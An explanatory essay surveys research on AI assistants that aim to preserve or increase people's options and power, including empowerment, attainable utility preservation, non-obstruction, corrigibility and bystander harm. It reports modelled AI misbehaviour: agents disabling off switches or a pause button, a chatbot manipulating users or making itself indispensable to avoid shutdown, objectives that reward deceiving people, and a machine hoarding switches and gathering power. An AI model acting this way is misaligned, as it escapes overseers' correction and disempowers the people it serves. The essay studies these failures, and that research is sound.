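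Predictability also reflects what people in general would write. In a summary for lay readers, Ellis and colleagues describe training the assistant on text that it is confident "every human would write". A programmer with an unusual plan will therefore get suggestions that fit the usual one. The model that judged predictability had access only to the code so far, not to the problem the code was meant to solve.

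This matters more if an assistant acts instead of suggesting. Ellis and colleagues expect that the approach could extend to assistants that detect when a person's next action is predictable and take it for them. The goal-inference assistant put the chance that the woman wanted the post abroad at 85 percent, so an assistant that took any action at least 80 percent likely would also accept the post for her. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion in a code editor in a second. But if the assistant sends the acceptance itself, the 80 percent rule is a form of goal inference and has the same weakness.

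### Tests beyond games and programming contests

Ellis and colleagues tested only competition problems, and note that real-world code often differs in style and difficulty. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether everyday chat assistants support their users' agency, but doesn't train them to do so. In one set of tests, a simulated user, usually a student, asks for guidance on a question but asks not to be told the answer. An assistant scores well if it gives real help and leaves the answer to the user. Empower's rule could do badly on these tests, because a line of code that any experienced programmer would predict may be the one a beginner needs to practice.

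Researchers have also begun to estimate empowerment from text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does this for AI agents, and Ellis and colleagues report that the estimates correlated strongly with the agents' performance on web tasks. This is some evidence that empowerment can be measured outside small simulated worlds, but an agent's empowerment differs from its user's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses falls in empowerment to measure harm to bystanders.

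*Who's in Charge?* calls for preference models that include empowerment as a training signal, because users' ratings may not reflect how a response later affects their ability to run their own lives. Training an assistant this way would require an estimate of empowerment that works for conversations about jobs, health or relationships, which have no grid squares to count or finished program to compare with.

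### Options have to be used up

Achieving a goal usually uses up options, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment can hinder the user. Du and colleagues saw this in *Lunar Lander*, where a hovering craft can go almost anywhere but loses that ability once it lands. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft in the air, in some cases preventing landing altogether.

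Franzmeyer and colleagues found the same problem in a simpler setting. They put an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor, where the leader could reach it without help. An assistant that looked only one step ahead, but gave weight to the leader's later choices, blocked the entrance because a corridor offers fewer moves than an open room. An assistant with a longer horizon stayed out of the way. The leader could always walk back out, so entering didn't reduce its options in the long run, whereas blocking the entrance put some squares out of its reach.

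A longer horizon doesn't help if the person can't come back. Suppose a woman is in a room with 20 squares, and a one-way tunnel leads to 3 more squares, where her goal is. While she is in the room and the tunnel is open, she can reach 23 squares, or 4.52 bits. If the assistant blocks the tunnel, she has 4.32 bits. If she goes in, she has 1.58 bits from then on. An assistant that adds up her empowerment over time, and expects her to go in soon, will block the tunnel. It gives up 0.2 bits per step until the time she would have gone in, and avoids losing more than 2.7 bits per step after that. Finishing a degree or signing a lease can also be a one-way step that reaches a person's goal but leaves her fewer options.

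The researchers avoided the problem by adjusting a setting until the assistant helped. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and kept 0.001, which led to the most landings. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend combining a long horizon with a high weight on later choices, because the leader then got the apple in both of their grid tests. They also ran AvE on those tests with every horizon from 1 to 12. It opened the door for the leader only at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both tests.

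The researchers had to know what the player or leader was trying to do to choose these settings. The trained assistant may not need to know a person's goal, but its designers had to know some goals to tell whether it was helping or getting in the way.

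## Preserving the ability to pursue many different goals

An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment has a reason to block a one-way tunnel even when her goal is at the far end. An assistant that only has to avoid destroying her options has no such reason, as long as it isn't penalized for options she gives up herself. Researchers first developed rules like this for robots, to prevent side effects such as breaking a vase while crossing a room because the reward didn't mention vases.

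Many of these rules rely on *attainable utility*, which is how well an agent can expect to do on a given goal from its current state. If goals are scored from 0 to 1, the woman with the job offer might have an attainable utility of 0.8 for working abroad while the offer is open and 0.3 once it lapses. Her attainable utility for living near her parents would hardly change. Empowerment sums up her situation in one number, whereas attainable utility gives a number for each goal, so it shows which goals an action helps or harms.

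### Keeping states within reach

One way to prevent side effects is to penalize a robot whenever it can no longer return to its starting state. But the penalty is then the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so after the first the robot has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the damage. They scored how easily the robot can reach each state, from 0 if it can't get there to 1 if it is there already. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away scores 0.90. The penalty, called *relative reachability*, is the average loss over all N states compared with a baseline state b:

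d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(now; s), 0)

Here R(b; s) is how easily the robot could reach state s from the baseline. The formula ignores gains, so the robot can't make up for losing one state by opening up another. Empowerment allows that trade. If an assistant caused the woman to lose her post abroad and found her one in a different city, her empowerment could stay the same, but relative reachability would count the loss in full.

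In one test, a robot had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. The older penalty was at its maximum for both routes, so the robot took the shortest. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

### The attainable utility penalty

Relative reachability requires a comparison of every state with every other, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used a set of goals instead. Under their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the agent has a main task and some auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. It only has to avoid changing how well it could pursue them. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

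Penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i after acting or after doing nothing. The agent then receives

Reward = task reward − λ × Penalty / Scale

The scale is the sum of the attainable utilities if it does nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose a cleaning robot can take a shortcut that knocks over a vase and ends beside its charger. Its auxiliary goals are to put the vase on a shelf, sweep the hall and keep its battery full. If it does nothing, its attainable utilities for these goals are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, which total 2.0. After the shortcut they are 0.2 (it might be able to glue the vase), 0.5 and 0.9. The absolute changes are 0.6, 0 and 0.2, so the penalty is 0.8, or 0.4 after dividing by the 2.0 total. With λ at 0.67, this subtracts 0.27 from the robot's reward. If the task is worth 1, the shortcut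 yields 0.73, and the robot will prefer a harmless detour that reduces its reward by less than 0.27.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses, including the gain of 0.2 here, to discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. A robot that is off can't achieve anything, so if its designers are about to shut it down, hiding from them raises its attainable utility for almost every goal. If only losses were penalized, it could hide without a penalty. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalizing every change also makes it harder for the robot to improve anything.

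That drawback would be much worse if the penalty covered a person's abilities instead of the robot's. An assistant that found the woman three more job offers would lose reward for raising her attainable utilities.

### Choosing a baseline

All these penalties compare the agent's situation with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took it off the belt, even though this didn't help with its own task. The blocked tunnel is the same kind of mistake. Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent maximizing its empowerment to interfere in this way too.

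The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized as long as the vase stays whole. In the experiments, the agent often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Daniel Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, describes a version in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as the cancer would have.

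The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing from the agent's current state. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and from then on the baseline includes an intact vase. The drawback is that the agent may not prevent delayed harm from its own earlier actions. In an example that Filan takes from later work by Krakovna, a robot opens the door of a house on a windy day. Once the door is open, the wind will break a vase if the robot does nothing, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized.

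Doing nothing can also be disastrous. At almost any moment on a winding road, a car would crash if the AI driving it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that the AI would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, doing nothing on Friday afternoon loses the woman the job offer, so an assistant with this baseline could let it lapse without penalty.

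### Experiments from 2019 and 2020

Turner and colleagues tried their method on five small grids. In each, the agent could cause a different side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. The table shows which versions got the best result on each grid.

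| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Full method, with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalty for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
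| Learned by trial and error | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The full method passed every test, but it had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead. The agent that had to learn by trial and error failed the shutdown test. It looked only one step ahead, and after doing nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch was therefore 1, but it would have been 250 if the comparison had been with being off. The learning agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never completed a task that required reaching a goal square.

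Relative reachability did worse mainly because this version used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about attainable utility.

On the crate grid, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a robot that breaks down can't do anything, and one that gets faster can do many things better. Random goals can therefore stand in for goals that nobody specified, at least in a world with a few dozen states.

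In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earned reward for tasks such as removing red cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect the reward. With a penalty based on a single auxiliary goal, the agent's side effects on the four tasks were about 28, 39, 63 and 75 percent of those of the same learning algorithm without the penalty. The agent earned more reward than that algorithm on two tasks, about the same on one and less on one.

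The single goal was to maximize a number from a neural network that had learned to compress what the agent saw while wandering around, so it was less random than it sounds. When the researchers instead used a random weighting of the brightness of each part of the screen, side effects fell by 48 percent on one task but only slightly on the others. They were surprised that four or eight goals gave worse results than one. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

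### Where the method stands

By 2021, Turner had become less optimistic about the method as a safeguard for very capable AI. He told AXRP that λ would control how much impact an AI may have, and that competition would put companies under pressure to allow too much. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but says that it does not reliably stop AI from seeking power.

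*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty for language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from separate overseers. The paper lists three limits of the original penalty: the agent must learn how well it could do on every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and the penalty gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

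A more basic problem for an assistant is that the method preserves the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, rather than those of the person it is meant to help. Suppose an assistant changes all of a woman's passwords to ones that only it knows. The assistant can still do everything it could do before, so it receives no penalty, but she can no longer open her own accounts.

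Filan raised a similar objection with Turner, saying that a broken vase seems bad because of what its owner can no longer do. Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He also argued that there is a limit to how badly things can go for people if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. By this argument, the woman can still tell the assistant which account to open, but she then has only the options that the assistant is willing to carry out.

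### Non-obstruction

Non-obstruction, which Turner proposed in 2020, protects the person's abilities instead. In symbols, an AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off)

Here V_P is how well the person would do on P if she pursued P as her goal. The condition concerns results, so the AI's intentions don't matter.

Turner illustrates this with a small game in which a person decides whether to switch on an AI. If she leaves it off, she can choose donuts or dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs for her. An AI that always chooses pancakes suits people who like pancakes best, but it obstructs anyone who would rather have dogs. One that always chooses dogs obstructs people who prefer donuts. Any fixed choice obstructs someone, because the outcome no longer depends on what the person wants. An AI that added pancakes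 to her options and let her choose would obstruct nobody.

With more goals, one can draw a graph with the goals on the horizontal axis and the person's attainable utility for each on the vertical axis. One line shows her attainable utility without the AI, and a second shows it with the AI. If the AI turns everything into paperclips, the second line spikes at "make paperclips" and is close to zero everywhere else. If the AI is helpful and specializes in painting things blue, the second line might peak at "paint things blue" and be slightly above the first for most other goals. The AI is non-obstructive if the second line doesn't fall below the first at any goal in the set. If a designer leaves torture out of the set, the AI can prevent torture and still be non-obstructive.

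This gives a test for manipulation. Turner imagines asking an AI to help you buy shoes. If you would end up with blue ones whatever you wanted at the start, the AI has probably manipulated you, and it has obstructed most of the preferences you could have had. Likewise, an assistant might describe the post abroad so selectively that the woman would accept it even if she most wanted to stay near her parents. That would obstruct the goal of staying, even though she accepted the post herself and nobody removed any of her options.

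Turner uses non-obstruction to explain why people want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that they can correct it and it doesn't manipulate them. Being able to correct an AI usually keeps it from obstructing you, but it could still obstruct you if it acted too fast for anyone to correct it. And an AI that hid and did nothing would obstruct nobody, even if no one could correct it.

### Control over the off switch

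*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyzes non-obstruction in a formal model where a person can ask an AI to shut down. Its main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window if the user does ask.

An AI is *obedient* if it always shuts down when asked. It *ensures vigilance* if the person asks it to shut down whenever, given what they know, that would be better than letting it continue. A proof shows that an AI meets both conditions exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behavior that leaves their vigilance intact.

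Correctly guessing what someone wants is therefore not enough. In one example, the chatbot manipulates the user and does the opposite of what they ask, but it correctly infers whether they would benefit from it shutting down, and shuts down if so. If the user only wants the chatbot to do as it is told, their expected utility is −1 when it is running and 0 when it is shut down.

An assistant can still pass by making itself indispensable. Suppose it has taken over all the woman's correspondence with the employer, and she would lose the offer if it were switched off on Thursday. Leaving it on is then better for her, whatever she thinks of it. This loophole exists because Carey and Everitt compare leaving the AI on with shutting it down after it has already acted, while Turner compares leaving it on with never switching it on. To close the loophole, Carey and Everitt add a condition of *caution*,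 which requires that people can always shut the AI down without being worse off than some neutral level.

That condition still allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. People who weighed the cure against the manipulation would leave it on.

Vigilance and caution also depend on what is actually good for the person, and an AI that knew what that was could pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating caution with methods such as attainable utility preservation, which favor small or reversible effects without knowing the person's exact values. They expect existing methods to fall short sometimes, because the theorem requires vigilance with certainty.

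### Counting the effects on other agents

In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues trained agents to take account of what others can achieve. Their agent receives its own reward plus a weighted share of the reward others can expect. It doesn't need to know who the others are, but it needs a list of the values they might place on each state, with a probability for each value.

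In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop with only one key. Each agent lost a point per step, and an agent that never got the key lost 100 more. When the first agent gave no weight to the other, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. With any weight between 1/90 and 1, the first agent took one extra step to return the key, and the scores were −25 and −33. With a weight above 1, it let the second agent go first, and the scores were −33 and −25. The lower threshold is 1/90 because the first agent lost one point by returning the key and saved the second agent 90.

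Another version counts only losses, which is closer to option preservation. In one test, several agents took turns playing with a doll, each entering from a different place. An agent that counted both gains and losses moved the doll closer to most of the others. An agent that counted only losses left it where it was, because moving it would have put it farther from one of them.

Protecting one agent can inconvenience another. In a different test, an agent that gave heavy weight to a garden owner's interests built a fence around the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer path. An assistant that serves one user would need similar weights for bystanders, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to compare gains and losses across agents. They also leave open where a realistic list of other people's values would come from. In most of their tests, the others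 act only after the first agent has finished. This setup might suit a household robot that works while everyone is out.

### Choosing the goals and modeling the person

Random goals worked on the grids because almost everything in those worlds was a crate, a vase or a person. A random goal for the real world would mostly concern things like the positions of air molecules, which an assistant could disturb or preserve without affecting anyone. Designers therefore have to choose the goals, or at least the terms used to describe them. A contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suspects that no impact measure can be both useful and entirely neutral about values, but doesn't think this rules out such measures, because picking a broad sample of things people care about may be much easier than learning all of someone's values.

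Non-obstruction is especially sensitive to which goals are included. If the set leaves out living near one's parents, an assistant can accept the post abroad without obstructing anything. If the set includes every possible goal, no AI can pass, because one possible goal is that nobody ever switches on an AI. Turner excludes silly goals, but someone has to decide which goals are silly. The condition also allows no trade-offs. An assistant that made the woman far better able to achieve a hundred goals and noticeably less able to achieve one would fail, even if she had never cared about that one.

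Turner's dissertation treats avoiding side effects as a game in which a person tells the AI its real goal only after it has begun to act. Until then, the AI should maximize its expected performance across the goals the person might plausibly reveal. This allows trade-offs, since unlikely goals count for less. But deciding which goals are likely is a large part of goal inference, even though the AI doesn't have to settle on one.

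Non-obstruction also requires predicting what the person would do for each goal, both with and without the AI. Turner says that nobody can work this out, and offers the condition as a tool for thinking about AI, not as something to program into it. An assistant that used it would have to approximate both predictions, and an error in either one could hide harm. Suppose the assistant files the employer's email in a folder the woman never opens. She would appear to have lost nothing if the assistant's model assumed either that she reads everything or that she would have missed the deadline anyway.

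## Measuring power over goals and sharing it among several people

Non-obstruction allows no trade-offs between goals. To weigh gains against losses, an assistant needs a way to add up a person's chances of achieving each of her possible goals. If it affects more than one person, it also needs a way to add up the results across people. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a measure that does both. In their 2026 paper, they derive most of it from axioms, conditions they think any such measure should meet.

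### One person's power

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states in which the person would have what she wants. The machine has a list of her possible goals and a model of how she would pursue each one, mistakes included. From these it calculates her *capability* for each goal, C. This is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if she no longer can. Otherwise it is

C(now) = γ × the average of C(next state)

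where γ is a discount slightly below 1. C is therefore the chance that she attains the goal, reduced a little for every step it takes. If she would succeed 90 percent of the time, always after ten steps, and γ is 0.99, then C is 0.81.

Her *individual power* is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

with the sum over all the goals on the list. Take ζ (zeta) to be 2, and suppose the woman with the job offer has a capability of 0.8 for working abroad, 1 for staying near her parents and 0.3 for starting a business. The squares add up to 1.73, which gives her 0.79 bits. If the offer lapses and her capability for working abroad drops to 0.3, she has 0.24 bits.

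The axioms determine most of this formula. If the names of goals don't matter, and a goal with the same chance of success in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher, then I must be a function of a sum over goals. If reducing every capability by the same factor never changes a ranking, each term must be a power of C. If a person's power over two unrelated parts of her life is the total of her power over each, the formula must take the logarithm of the sum over goals. The axioms for C are looser, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest formula that met them.

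Another axiom, a preference for reliability, makes ζ greater than 1. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two different outcomes, she can aim for any of four goals, each with a 0.5 chance. With ζ at 2, the squares of these chances add up to 1, so she has 0 bits. The 2026 paper argues for 2 partly because pure luck then counts as the exact opposite of control. A person who can pick any of four outcomes has 2 bits, and a person who has a 1 in 4 chance of each, whatever she does, has −2 bits.

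As a side effect, the reliability axiom rewards the machine for making an easy goal easier at the expense of a hard one. The measure squares the chance of success on each goal and adds the results, so chances of 0.9 and 0.1 on two goals score 0.82, while 0.5 on each scores 0.5. This leaves the person worse off if the hard goal is the one she actually has.

Individual power and empowerment can rank the same situations quite differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments of 50 states each and ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Every outcome in these environments counted as a goal, which should have made agreement easier.

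### Adding up several people

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and ξ (xi) sets how heavily inequality counts. Take ξ to be 1. If one person has 3 bits and another has 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2, and P is 0.68. If each has 2 bits, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4, and P is 1. The even split scores higher, although the two people have 4 bits between them in both cases.

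Some of the axioms carry over from individual power, and two concern sharing. One requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. The other requires that some losses be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Either of these two axioms, together with the rest, determines the formula.

The 2026 paper allows any ξ above 0, while the 2025 version recommended at least 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. With ξ at 1, taking that choice away from one person lowers P even if someone else goes from two options to a million. But if two other people each go from two options to more than four, P rises. In general, gains by k people who start with two options cannot make up for the loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person's last choice against gains by everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33,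 and P would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

Adding anyone who isn't all-powerful to the formula's sum also lowers P. With ξ still at 1, one person with 2 bits gives a P of 2, but two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. A machine that could influence who was in the sum would therefore have a reason to prevent births or to stop counting someone as a person. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with who counts as human, when the approach covers very many people, but they don't solve them.

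A similar formula adds up P over time and across uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^t × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The sum runs over future steps t, γᵣ is the machine's own discount, and E is the average over what might happen. The axioms are less restrictive here, since they also permit versions that ignore uneven power over time or even favor it. Heitzig and Potham chose positive values of η and ρ, which penalize unevenness and uncertainty. The machine then picks actions with a higher L more often, but doesn't always pick the one with the highest, in case the measure has left out something important.

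### What a machine with this objective would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out what such a machine would do in small invented situations. In one, the machine can label its buttons with the tasks it will perform and commit to those labels. The objective favors this because people attain more of their goals when they can predict how the machine will respond. The objective therefore leads the machine to follow orders, even without information about which task people want.

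Asking for confirmation helps only up to a point. If a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and γ is 0.99, obeying immediately gives her a capability of 0.89. Asking once raises this to 0.96. Asking twice gives slightly less than asking once, because the extra rounds take time.

The machine also limits how many options it offers. For a noisily rational person with a β of 2, the menu that maximizes individual power has about six options. By the same formula, she would pick the option she wanted from that menu only 60 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent from a menu of two. The best menu by this measure can therefore be frustrating to use.

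The machine splits money equally between two people if each person's power grows in proportion to their money, or more slowly. If power grows much faster than money, the machine may give everything to one of them, as it does in an example where a person's power is the square of their share.

The machine's acceptance of correction is less secure. It usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently end its help to people. In one calculation, a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the machine's help and 90 without it. The machine leaves the pause button on only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven, so it disables the button when she is most likely to use it.

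The machine can also be very protective. In an example from the 2025 paper, it can choose whether to give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. With a γᵣ of 0.99, it hands over the pill only if her chance of taking it at any given step is below about one in a million.

The objective can reward deception. Suppose two people want different things, and each can insist or yield. If both insist, each has a 1 in 6 chance of success. If only one insists, that person succeeds for certain and the other has a 1 in 3 chance. If both yield, each has a 3 in 4 chance. When they predict each other correctly, one insists and the other yields. But if the machine convinces each that the other will insist, both yield, and P is higher. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people expect of each other and what the machine predicts they will do.

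Almost none of this has been tested. The only experiment, in the 2025 paper, placed one robot and one simulated person in a small grid where a locked door blocked the person's way. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. With only one person in the grid, the experiment did not test how the machine shares power. For small games, the 2026 paper proves its results about menus, confirmation, commitments and the two buttons. It offers others, such as following social norms, as hypotheses.

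### Harm to bystanders

The assistants in most empowerment experiments served one person and ignored everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, leaving the manager with more flexibility and the rest of the team with less.

The paper defines *bystander disempowerment* as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

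where J is the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three steps, added up over a whole run with later steps discounted. The reference assistant acts at random. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

The researchers generated 400 random layouts on a grid of 25 squares, each with a user, a bystander, boxes and walls. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 layouts each. For every layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a goal. They call the second approach goal inference, although according to the appendix this assistant can observe the goal. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

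| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistants had more ways to help, so their objective mattered more. The researchers suggest that an empowerment assistant that can move any box has many ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

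Freezing stops the bystander for three steps. The researchers hypothesize that this helps an assistant pursuing one particular goal for the user, because it keeps the bystander from getting in the way, but helps the empowerment assistant less, because its estimates already allow for the bystander's movements. The empowerment assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating futures in which the bystander moves at random. The explanation depends on this method, and an assistant that predicted the bystander's movements more accurately might find freezing worthwhile.

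With the empowerment objective, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them also sometimes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run, which did not happen with goal inference.

The percentages depend heavily on the setup, in which every layout starts with the user nearly boxed in and three agents share a very small space. Using a random assistant as the reference also makes some harmless behavior look harmful. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves it alone counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant.

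### Whose options count

One remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tested this joint objective on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with the user-only assistant.

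A plain sum is the same whether two people have 3 bits and 1 bit of power or 2 bits each, whereas Heitzig and Potham's formula scores the even split higher. Neither method determines how much weight a user should get compared with a stranger. The researchers used equal weights and say there is no correct answer to check the weights against. Their assistant would also have to know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

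The choice matters a great deal for a personal assistant. Suppose the woman's assistant gets her another week to decide about the post abroad. The employer's second-choice candidate, who is out of work, then has to wait another week for an answer. An assistant that maximized P for everyone might decline the post on her behalf so that the candidate, who has fewer options, could have it. Few people would want an assistant that did this.

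The weighting is also a problem in care work. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, note that caregivers often aim to improve a person's general autonomy, not just to help with a particular task. That makes empowerment a natural objective for a care robot, but a robot that increases one resident's autonomy may obstruct another resident.

Heitzig and Potham sketch a compromise in an appendix. The assistant would work for its own user, but take only actions that aren't expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. The woman could then keep her extra week, unless it reduced other people's power enough to break the rule.

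### An assistant that gathers power

An assistant that tries to increase people's power may end up with a lot of power itself, because resources help with that goal as they do with many others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the general argument that power is useful for many different goals, so AI systems with any of those goals may seek it, though the paper adds that the argument can be challenged in many ways. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an AI that manages a company's supply chain seeks power because doing so is effective, without wanting power in any human sense.

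*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent that maximizes its own empowerment seeks control even when no outside reward depends on it. Such an agent has a more direct motive to gather power than Heitzig and Potham's machine would. Their objective contains no term for the machine's own power, so the machine would gather power only as a means or as a by-product.

In their example of how this could happen, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls something in the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The robot hands those over at once. It keeps the rest, because the person couldn't use them and handing them over would delay the next box. With every box, the person gains some power, but the robot gains more. If the next box opens only after someone has flipped the switches the robot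 kept, the robot flips them itself.

Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem, since the person's power grows too. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) likewise treats the conditions under which AI's gains in power would disempower people as a separate question. In the example with the switches, the robot could use its share against the person if its objective later changed.

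A related weakness is that individual power includes whatever a person can do with the machine's help. If an assistant held all the woman's passwords but opened her accounts whenever she asked, her capabilities would stay high, and the measure would not reflect how dependent she had become. Heitzig and Potham suggest, but have not tested, including in the machine's predictions a small chance that it will break down or start trying to minimize people's power. This would give the machine a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

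The machine could also raise its score by influencing which goals are on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are studying this problem in a companion paper. They do not claim that individual power or empowerment is a safe objective on its own. For systems already in use, they propose monitoring how often people attain the goals they pursue, compared with how often they would by chance. They advise against training a system on this measure, because doing so would corrupt it. Even monitoring could fail to reveal the password problem, since the logs would record the woman getting into her accounts every time.

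## When keeping an option open is worth its cost

Empowerment and individual power both rise when a person keeps an option, but neither measure shows how much she should give up to keep it. If the woman with the job offer takes another week to decide, she may lose a week's salary and annoy her future boss. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, mostly because of disputes about whether to build on wild land.

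### Paying for guaranteed access

In 1964, Burton Weisbrod pointed out that people may be willing to pay for access to something they never end up using. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) explains his example of a privately owned park of giant sequoias. Suppose the owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay, and still loses money. Closing the park then looks efficient. But some people who have never visited would pay a little to be sure they could go one day, and the owner has no way of charging them. Weisbrod thought this mattered most for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that are very expensive to bring back once gone.

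Suppose a man has an even chance of ever wanting to visit a park, and a visit would be worth $100 to him. On average, the park is worth $50 to him. If he would pay $55 today for guaranteed entry, the extra $5 is the *option value*. Long, an early critic, thought there was no such extra and called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", meaning it was just the ordinary benefit of future visits under a new name.

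In 1972, Richard Schmalensee showed that option value can be negative. Suppose the man would only want to visit if he became rich. If he buys the guarantee and stays poor, he has spent money he badly needs on something he won't use. Because of that risk, he might pay only $45 for the guarantee, which makes the option value −$5. Graham-Tomasi notes in *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) that later research traced this kind of option value to people's aversion to risk. This kind of option value therefore gives no general reason to keep options open.

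### Waiting in order to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found a reason that applies even to people who don't mind risk, as did Claude Henry in the same year. A government that builds on wild land can't undo it. If it waits, it may learn how valuable the land is in its natural state, and can then decide. *Quasi-option value* is the extra worth of delaying an irreversible step because one can learn in the meantime. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as

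quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning

This can't be negative, because the decision maker is free to ignore what she learns.

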